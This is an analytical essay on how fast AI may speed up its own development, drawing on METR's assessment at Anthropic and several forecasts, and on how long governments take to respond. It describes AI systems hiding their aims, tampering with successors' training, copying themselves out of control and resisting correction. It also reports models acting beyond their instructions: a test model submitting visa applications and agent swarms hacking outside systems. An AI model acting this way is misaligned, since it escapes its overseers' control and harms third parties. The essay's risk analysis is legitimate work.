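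Davidson also doubts that manufacturing is a useful guide. The economic estimates come from modest changes in the ratio of workers to machines, whereas a takeoff could multiply thinking work a thousandfold or more. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. Lifland and Kokotajlo surveyed eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as their company's best. AI systems might also design better experiments, stop failing ones early, or find improvements that need little compute. Davidson therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, though this estimate relies heavily on his and other researchers' intuitions about how much such steps could achieve.

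Data from AI companies hasn't settled the dispute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of its model suggested that thinking work could replace compute. The other, which accounted for the rising cost of frontier experiments, suggested that researchers need both.

Another worry is that past researchers may have found easy improvements each time larger computers became available. If the number of chips were fixed, researchers would run out of these improvements, and some new algorithms might help only in training runs too large to afford. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may instead have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have more compute. If so, they might find different improvements once compute stopped growing.

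Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute in under a year. That is nearly 17 doublings. Fewer doublings in that time might already be too fast for institutions, so the chance of a takeoff they can't keep up with could be considerably higher.

### Training time, stubborn tasks and factories

Training a leading model can take months, however quickly AI researchers come up with ideas. If every doubling in the r = 1.5 example needed a separate two-month training run after the research had finished, the total would rise from 13 months to 23. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, they could train a model in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left to make it better. They could also improve the tools around a model, or adjust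 it after training, without training a new one from scratch. Training time would then mainly delay a takeoff rather than prevent it, but a ten-month delay could be very valuable to a government that needs 15 months to respond.

Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that step free, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help unevenly in this way, so progress could come in spurts that stall when the remaining step becomes the bottleneck. Eth and Davidson answer that people could concentrate on the tasks AI can't do. That would help, but progress would depend on how fast people work until AI could do those tasks too. Good training data could be a similar bottleneck, unless AI can produce it.

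Building chip factories and data centres takes longer than writing software and can meet political resistance. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 US data-centre projects after local opposition, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues cite. But the times in the table already assume that nobody adds chips, so halting chip growth would not by itself stop a software takeoff. New chips would make progress faster, and higher revenue from better AI would help companies pay for them.

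### Software and physical technology

Software could get much better without quickly changing the physical world. An AI can test a new algorithm on chips that already exist, but a new battery or aircraft requires materials, machines and physical tests. Cotra argues in *Not all short timelines are created equal* that much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from different expectations about progress in physical technology.

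Cotra imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as materials, robotics and spacecraft. On the fast view, AI improves its own software and becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology barely changes. It then takes only months or even days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI must also automate the physical work of making chips and everything else it runs on before progress takes off. That takes years, and people see physical changes along the way. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all and think AI will only modestly speed up research or keep it from stagnating.

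Physical technology matters most if losing control requires an AI, or a country using one, to overpower everyone else. A six-month lead in AI could be decisive if it produced weapons centuries ahead of everyone else's. An AI without robots also depends on people to supply electricity and repair data centres, which gives them a way to stop it.

But people have to use that power while it still works. An AI could hide its aims, tamper with the training of its successors or copy itself to other computers without any new physical technology. If people didn't notice, or relied on the AI too heavily to switch it off, the point of no return could come while factories and armies looked much as they do now. Kokotajlo's confined AGI is a more extreme case, because it has not left its developer's computers. So software progress is the safer guide to the deadline, even though a takeover might later depend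 on physical machines.

Not all software progress brings the deadline closer. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad abilities that matter in the wider economy. They think faster progress in narrow abilities is more likely in the near term, because AI can easily check its own results in programming and mathematics. An AI that was very good at making training cheaper but poor at strategy or persuasion would be less able to escape human control. But it might discover how to train models to learn new skills from very little data, and its abilities could then broaden quickly.

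## How fast is AI speeding up its own development now?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its research from inside the company between August 12 and October 29, 2026. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, whether AI was the cause. It published its assessment on November 5, and within a week the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to earlier dates.

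### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

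The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for the choice of method. When METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

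The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Its other explanation is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make comparing their scores misleading.

Unreleased models' scores make it hard to argue that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump and that the pace of progress was otherwise unchanged. Outsiders who looked only at released models could still have argued this and easily missed the acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Even specialists had expected less acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

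### Is AI the cause?

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, but thinks other factors probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers at the company saw "signs of life".

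Readers have to take the 80% largely on trust, because Anthropic redacted evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The company told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable if one fears a race, but the redactions leave the public with the benchmark scores and very little evidence about why they rose.

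Anthropic's rate of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments opened in 2024, suggests that this might simply be the gain OpenAI got from reasoning training a year earlier, rather than an effect of AI assistance. In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled and then stayed steady, while Anthropic's did not change at the time. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's acceleration, because AI agents were not good enough then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lends nostalgebraist's explanation some support, since it found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

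The timing suggests that both explanations could be partly right. Lifland and colleagues report that the coding speed-up in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in the seven months to April 2026. A speed-up of 1.25 times in autumn 2025 was far too small to double the pace of progress, so something else must have started the acceleration, though AI may have sustained it since. The next year should help show which is the main cause. If it was reasoning training, Anthropic's pace should stay at about double the old one, as OpenAI's did. If it is AI, and AI keeps improving, the pace should keep rising.

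### Why doubling the pace takes more than doubling productivity

Researchers' work is only one of the inputs to AI progress, so AI must make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. A doubling is therefore a larger effect than it may sound next to reports of engineers who work several times faster. Cotra works through the arithmetic in three steps.

Models improve because developers use more training compute and find better algorithms. Growth in compute has not sped up, so all of the acceleration has to come from algorithms. If compute and algorithms each contributed half of the progress to begin with, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress (½ × 3 + ½ = 2). If algorithms contributed two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because AI may not be responsible for the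 whole acceleration.

The second step accounts for the compute that experiments need. Cotra assumes that compute and researchers' work matter equally, so the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the square root of each. If compute stays the same, researchers must get 4 to 9 times as much done for algorithms to improve 2 to 3 times as fast.

Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The number of human researchers still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, the necessary gain might be about tenfold, as if every researcher had ten days of working time for each day that passed.

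Under the same assumptions, if productivity doubled, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

A tenfold gain is high compared with the other evidence. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Greenblatt, early in 2026, put the gain in labour productivity at about 1.6 times. That is well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the true gain.

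In July, METR (2026) published a calculation by its researcher Thomas Kwa of the overall gain from producing eight times as much code. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, a standard economic formula gives a gain of √8, or about 2.8 times. The gain is between 2.3 and 2.7 times if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and it would be lower still if AI writes longer code for the same purpose or code that is barely worth having.

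Cotra notes that by autumn, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a productivity gain of about 12 times. This fits the tenfold estimate well but is weak support for it, because METR had criticised the company's earlier staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and METR's own research had found that people judge such gains poorly. If Kwa's figure was about right for the spring, productivity would have had to more than triple in a few months to reach a tenfold gain. That could have happened, because Anthropic's internal models improved a lot over the summer. Otherwise, either AI is responsible for less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or Cotra's formula overstates the productivity gain required. Cotra says the tenfold figure is very uncertain.

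### How much of the work does AI do?

Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI R&D work AI does with only high-level supervision from people. The estimate was 26% in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. The increase matters for oversight because people see less of the work in detail.

The 26% figure does not measure how much faster research has become. If AI did that 26% instantly and didn't help with the other 74%, the company would finish its work 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be much larger, because AI also helps people with the rest, or smaller, if the 26% consists of easy tasks that were never delaying the work.

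The figure also doesn't show when AI will do all of the work. Mowshowitz reports that Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as the first ones. A company may well automate the easiest tasks first, in which case the last few per cent could take longer than the trend suggests.

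Judging the effect on safety also requires knowing which kind of research AI is helping. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capability and safety work, but Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

Data from other companies look much less dramatic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures on the length of real tasks that AI completes, measured by how long a person would need. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that by September the best models should have completed 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam calculates that 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

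These comparisons are a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of what AI can do unsupervised. They are weaker evidence about the speed of research, because an AI that often fails at long tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time if its failures are quick to spot. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible, and Anthropic may be ahead of the other two companies. Naam discusses both objections, and complains that Anthropic has not published comparable data that would settle whether it is ahead.

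### Have discoveries sped up?

If AI is making research faster, there should also be more discoveries. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, METR (2026) checked public records for a change in trend around January 2026. By August, people were finding software vulnerabilities much faster. Mathematical results were coming somewhat faster, though these are harder to count. Optimisations, such as more efficient algorithms, had not accelerated dramatically.

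The last finding is the most relevant here because the feedback loop would need better algorithms to keep going. It is weak evidence against the idea that AI had transformed this kind of research by the summer. But AI companies have a strong incentive to keep better training methods secret, so the most important discoveries may never be published. The study also came out just as METR's staff were starting work at Anthropic, and it cannot show what happened in the autumn.

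### From a measurement to a date

On November 10, Lifland and colleagues used METR's result to revise their forecasts. They estimated that the use of AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In August, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%. The estimated speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario some of them had written in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In August they had thought the world was moving only 70–90% as fast as that scenario.

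They then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive, using several methods.

| Method | Forecast for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
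| Tom Davidson's simple model, which assumes a software-driven takeoff | During 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the project's full model in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates span about a year and a half, which is fairly close agreement for forecasts of this kind. But the methods share much of their evidence. Several start from METR's estimate and others from Anthropic's own figures, so an error in either would shift more than one date in the table.

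The February date deserves the least weight. It comes from a model in which the present situation was very unlikely, and the few runs that match it may do so for the wrong reasons. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later. But three of the simple extrapolations leave out any further acceleration from automation, and including it would make their dates earlier.

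A simpler calculation from the project's August update shows how much the forecast for an Automated Coder (AC) depends on the present speed-up in coding. It assumes that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an AC arrives when coding is 20 times as fast as it would be without AI. Kokotajlo's estimate of a twofold speed-up in August leads to an AC in May 2028. If the speed-up had already reached tenfold by November, as Cotra's arithmetic suggests, the same formula would give an AC in spring 2027, about a year earlier.

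These methods helped shape the authors' shared forecast, which assumes no deliberate slowdown, of a SAR in 2027 and a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. The project had earlier estimated about 18 months between an AC and a TED-AI. At that pace, an AC in January 2027 would lead to a TED-AI in mid-2028, so the new forecast implies either that an AC is almost here or that the later stages will go faster than the project previously thought.

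### Christiano, Erdil and the time each forecast leaves

Suppose that people who could act on the danger recognised it in November 2026. This assumption is generous to most governments, but it gives the forecasts a common starting point.

If Lifland and colleagues are right, a SAR will probably arrive between 2 and 14 months after that date, and there is roughly an even chance of a TED-AI within the same 14 months. The time to respond could run out when the SAR arrives, because they expect companies to be unable to align it in time, and a company that let a misaligned SAR design its successors might not regain control. If the SAR arrived in mid-2028, the latest date in their table, people would have about 20 months to respond.

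Under Paul Christiano's forecast, there is a one in three chance that the window is 12 months or less. The superintelligence he has in mind could overthrow a government, so its arrival is by definition close to the point of no return. In the interview Patel published, Christiano argued that AI companies are on a path to very powerful AI and that a rapid intelligence explosion could take them the rest of the way. He thinks even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling it.

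Christiano also said the window could close before the superintelligence exists, because AI companies do not protect their models and methods well enough to stop someone from stealing them partway through the intelligence explosion. A company that then saw its models becoming dangerous could no longer end the danger by slowing down, because the thief could carry on. He thinks the risk of a takeover within the year would be significantly above 10% if developers proceeded at full speed, without precautions that slowed them much.

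Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects much more time. His forecast gives about a 20% chance that the window is shorter than roughly 25 months, the time from November 2026 to the end of 2028. His median date for full automation is about 14 years away, but the window could close well before then, since an AI might escape control without being able to do every job.

Erdil's main reason is that he doubts a software-driven takeoff. In his debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, published by Patel, he said there was too little evidence that AI could keep improving itself by many orders of magnitude with a fixed amount of compute and roughly fixed data from the outside world. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to take over the whole research process in 2027, and that the resulting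 faster progress would remove weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data.

METR's result does not show whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is right, because Anthropic's compute was still growing and Erdil's doubt is about what would happen if that growth stopped. But according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding favours Kokotajlo's view, though outsiders cannot check the details.

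The two agreed, however, that their probabilities were not hugely different and that the world needed a plan either way. If Lifland and colleagues are right, a government that needs 15 months to respond would probably be too late to prevent a SAR. On Christiano's forecast, there is at least a one in three chance that it would be too late to prevent a superintelligence. Even on Erdil's forecast, it would be taking a considerable risk unless it could act faster than governments usually do.

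## How long do institutions take to act?

The time governments take to act varies widely. In 2008 the US Congress authorised a $700 billion bank rescue 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Governments took more than 13 years to agree on limits for the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer. Dividing a response into stages shows how long each one takes and how much time preparation can save.

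### The stages of a response

A government that wanted to stop a dangerous AI project would have to get through roughly five stages:

1. Agreeing that there is a problem. A law needs a majority, and a treaty needs many governments. Visible harm shortens this stage.
2. Choosing a measure. This can take days if researchers or officials have already worked out what to do, and years if they haven't.
3. Authorising it. An official who already has the legal power can sign an order in a day. A new law usually takes months or years.
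4. Building the capacity. Someone has to hire inspectors, write technical standards or make equipment. Money helps, and so does starting early.
5. Taking effect. Companies have to change what they do, and the change has to reduce the danger. This is often the hardest stage to shorten once a government has chosen its measure.

In the stopping-distance test, the time to decide covers agreeing and choosing, the time to act covers authorising and building capacity, and the time for the action to work is the last stage.

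The stages can overlap. In 2020 governments paid companies to manufacture COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Some of that money was bound to be wasted, but doses were ready when regulators approved the vaccines.

### Four real responses

| Case | Start of the clock | Measure authorised | Measure begins to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | June 1974: Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland publish their warning in *Nature* | September 1987: governments adopt the Montreal Protocol (13 years) | January 1989: the protocol enters into force (14½ years) |
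| COVID-19 vaccines | January 2020: scientists publish the virus's genome | 2 December 2020: the UK authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine (under 11 months) | 8 December 2020: first vaccination outside a trial (11 months) |
| US bank rescue | 15 September 2008: Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy | 3 October 2008: the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act becomes law (18 days) | 28 October 2008: the Treasury makes its first payments to banks (6 weeks) |
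| EU AI Act | April 2021: the European Commission proposes the law | August 2024: the Act enters into force (3 years 3 months) | December 2027 and August 2028: duties for high-risk AI (6½ and 7¼ years) |

These times depend on the starting date. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and the Montreal Protocol followed only 28 months later. The bank rescue looks slower if it is counted from March 2008, when the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed. The figures for the AI Act understate the full response time because they start in April 2021, after the Commission had already agreed that there was a problem and chosen a measure.

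Counting only the time until a treaty enters into force also understates how long a response takes. The Montreal Protocol at first required only a freeze in production and use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, followed by gradual cuts. A 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations expected the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover to its 1980 state around 2066.

The EU's AI Act shows how long it can take for a proposed law to take effect. The European Commission's proposal focused on particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the text. They added rules for general-purpose models and reached a deal in December 2023. Those rules have applied since August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force.

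The high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, the technical standards were late and some member states had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. Legislators took 39 months to turn the original proposal into law, and building the capacity to apply it will have taken at least another 40. The amendment took about eight months, so the EU can change a law fairly quickly when the change gives companies more time.

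### What made the fast responses fast

In the two fast cases, officials already had much of the legal power they needed. The day after Lehman failed, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion, using an emergency power from 1932. The British medicines regulator authorised the first vaccine under 2012 regulations that allow unlicensed medicines to be supplied temporarily in an emergency.

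People had also done much of the thinking in advance. Researchers studying MERS, a related virus, had found how to stabilise the protein that a vaccine needs to imitate. The US National Institutes of Health and the company Moderna could therefore design their vaccine within days of seeing the genome. Testing took most of the remaining eleven months. Likewise, in April 2008 two Treasury officials had written a plan called "Break the Glass" for rescuing the banks in a crisis.

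Visible harm persuaded people who would otherwise have refused to act. The House of Representatives rejected the bank rescue on Monday 29 September 2008. US share prices fell by almost 9% that day, and the House passed a revised bill that Friday. The ozone hole is a less certain example. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later wrote that the hole did not drive the Montreal Protocol talks, because scientists had not yet shown what caused it.

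Having fewer decision makers also made action faster. A few officials at the Treasury and the Federal Reserve designed the bank rescue. The United States banned the ozone-depleting chemicals in most aerosol sprays in only four years, but a treaty took longer because it had to satisfy dozens of governments.

Less encouragingly, the bank rescue and the vaccines gave people something they wanted, whereas the Montreal Protocol and the AI Act restricted what companies could do. Restrictions can also be fast. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash. It already had the power to do this alone, and the harm was plain. But the regulator had let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash, more than four months earlier.

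### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

AI comes closest to meeting the condition that there are few decision makers. So few companies build the most capable American models that their leaders could fit around one table. But a response that covered every leading project would also have to include Chinese developers, who answer to a different government.

AI systems have caused visible harm in a series of incidents, and officials have reacted, but nothing so far resembles a bank failure or a pandemic. A disaster large enough to convince everyone of the danger might also come too late for society to recover.

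The US government has limited legal power to act. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets developers give national security agencies early access to powerful models. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a release. A president might try to stop a project with emergency powers written for other purposes, but companies could challenge that in court, and officials would have to work out how to use those powers during the emergency.

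AI compares worst with COVID-19 on prior research. Vaccine designers already knew which protein to target, and regulators knew how to test the vaccine. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how to align an AI far beyond human ability. A government can still order a company to stop training a model without knowing how to align it, so this lack of knowledge delays a lasting solution more than it delays an emergency halt.

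### The American response in autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called the one-page accord Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet.

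The first steps after that came quickly. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force to oversee AI policy (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). By 13 October, the task force had taken its first action, prompted by an incident in which an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of such incidents. They also plan a reporting system to give the government early warning of hacks and other problems (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

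The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. So the government is still choosing its longer-term measures while the companies carry out the first ones.

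The accord set no deadlines. The companies and the task force agreed on deadlines on 3 December, more than two months after the signing. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists five commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

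If the companies keep to these dates, they will have minimum standards four months after signing. They can move this fast partly because a voluntary promise needs no law to authorise it, but this also means there is no such law for punishing a company that breaks the promise. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the text says only that it may make sense over time to turn the steps into laws and regulations. According to a White House account reported by Bloomberg, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

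Even if companies comply fully, the December deadline only marks the start of an audit. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The internal controls are meant to check the alignment of models and keep them from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These controls address the kind of incident seen this year, but none of the five dated commitments requires a company to stop training a model that fails an audit.

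Self-policing also relies on executives acting on bad news from their own staff. Basu recounts that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor and a board committee could help if they see such warnings and someone is required to respond to them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the accord but called it only "a start".

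In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the Biden administration, among other things, to test their systems before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Private sector helps lead the way* (2023). Amazon and Microsoft signed then but are not among the six companies in the new accord. Later in 2023, President Biden signed an order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, then created a voluntary review of new models 17 months later, in June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. A president can sign an executive order much faster than Congress can pass a law, but the next president can cancel it just as fast, and officials then have to rebuild the lost capacity.

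Some rules already bind the companies. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and it allows fines. But it applies to models put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. The new promises might also gain some legal force, because US consumer law forbids companies to deceive the public. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces much of that law, is one of the task force's leaders. But a case would come only after a company broke a promise, and it could take years.

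Federal law has changed less. The White House (2026) proposed a *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, but it was still a proposal in July.

A binding order does not guarantee prompt action either. On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still using the old term nearly ten weeks later. The example is trivial, but inspecting an AI company is much harder than changing a word.

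### Acting too early or too late

Because building capacity takes so long, it helps to start early. The British scholar David Collingridge explained why this is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and the problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time other harms became clear, people had organised their towns and working lives around driving.

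The original proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, which is an example of the first half of the dilemma. The United States may be facing the second half. Rugaber and colleagues report that investment in data centres has sped up economic growth and raised share prices, which gives many people a reason to oppose slowing AI development. The second half could also be worse for AI than it was for cars, because a sufficiently capable system might resist attempts to change it.

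Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can correct later. The Montreal Protocol, for example, let its members tighten the agreed cuts without every country ratifying a new treaty, and within three years they had replaced a planned halving of the main chemicals with a complete phase-out. A law on AI could similarly let a regulator update its technical thresholds. That would save time at the authorising stage, though the regulator would still need staff who understood the newest models.

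Legal scholars call a related idea the pacing problem, after a 2011 book edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Technology changes continuously, and often faster and faster, while laws change occasionally and after long procedures, so rules tend to describe the technology of several years ago. AI that speeds up its own development would make this worse. If progress doubled in speed, a law that takes 39 months would arrive after 78 months' worth of progress at the old rate.

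Comparing speeds does not settle whether control is adequate, however. A slow law is dangerous only if the point of no return comes before the law works. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a gap between what AI systems can do and what developers and governments can understand, limit and interrupt. It notes that the gap can grow harmlessly while safeguards still have a margin, and that it may already be unsafe even if it stays the same.

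### Do institutions adapt faster than critics expect?

Critics of the pacing problem say it compares new technology with new statutes and ignores everything else institutions do. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses has argued that most existing law still works when technology changes, and only some of it becomes unclear or outdated. Fraud, for example, is still illegal when the fraudster uses AI. Courts can also adapt old rules without waiting for a legislature. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes a proposal for handling injuries caused by AI agents. It would keep parts of existing law and replace others with clearer rules that favour the injured.

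Legislatures are also acting. According to LawAI, US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and almost 150 became law. The EU wrote rules for general-purpose models and began applying them less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. The critics' strongest evidence is the bank rescue, because few people would have predicted that Congress could authorise $700 billion in under three weeks. Forecasts based on how institutions behave in ordinary times may badly underestimate what they can do in an emergency.

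Chan and colleagues warn that human and institutional responses may not speed up along with AI, and that understanding a new technology and responding to it already takes years. But they think rapid progress could focus politicians' attention and lead to reforms. It could also push them into hasty measures, such as restrictions that are too broad or that nobody can enforce.

The objection is convincing about agreeing and authorising, but much weaker about the later stages. Congress could act in 18 days because the Treasury only had to send money to banks through an existing financial system. Governments mostly lack the people and methods needed to inspect AI projects. The number of bills is also a poor measure of readiness for loss of control, because the new state laws cover subjects as varied as deepfakes and biased decisions.

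Courts are also limited because they mostly act after someone has suffered harm. In the fast cases, governments also began after a bank had failed or a virus had spread, but acting late still did a great deal of good. The ozone layer can recover even though governments let the damage continue for years. Institutions that rely on an emergency to speed them up can handle dangerous AI only if the emergency leaves enough time for the remaining stages. If a disaster leaves six months and inspectors need a year to become effective, passing the law in 18 days will not be enough.

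## Can the window be made longer?

Society can gain time by slowing capability research, which postpones the point of no return, or by preparing measures beforehand, which shortens the response. The government in the earlier example was three months late, so either preparing early or postponing the point of no return slightly longer would be enough.

### Slow down, pause or stop?

Dario Amodei bases his case for slowing down on two developments in summer 2026. AI progress sped up, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

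Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with much the same access as employees. He also proposed that democratic governments and companies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that those governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. But he thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to show how a capable agent might go wrong.

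*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and pacing. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay great benefits, and he believes developers can build AI safely.

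The AI Futures Project wants a pause as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. The American lead over China is much shorter than that. A pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, while the two governments negotiated a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

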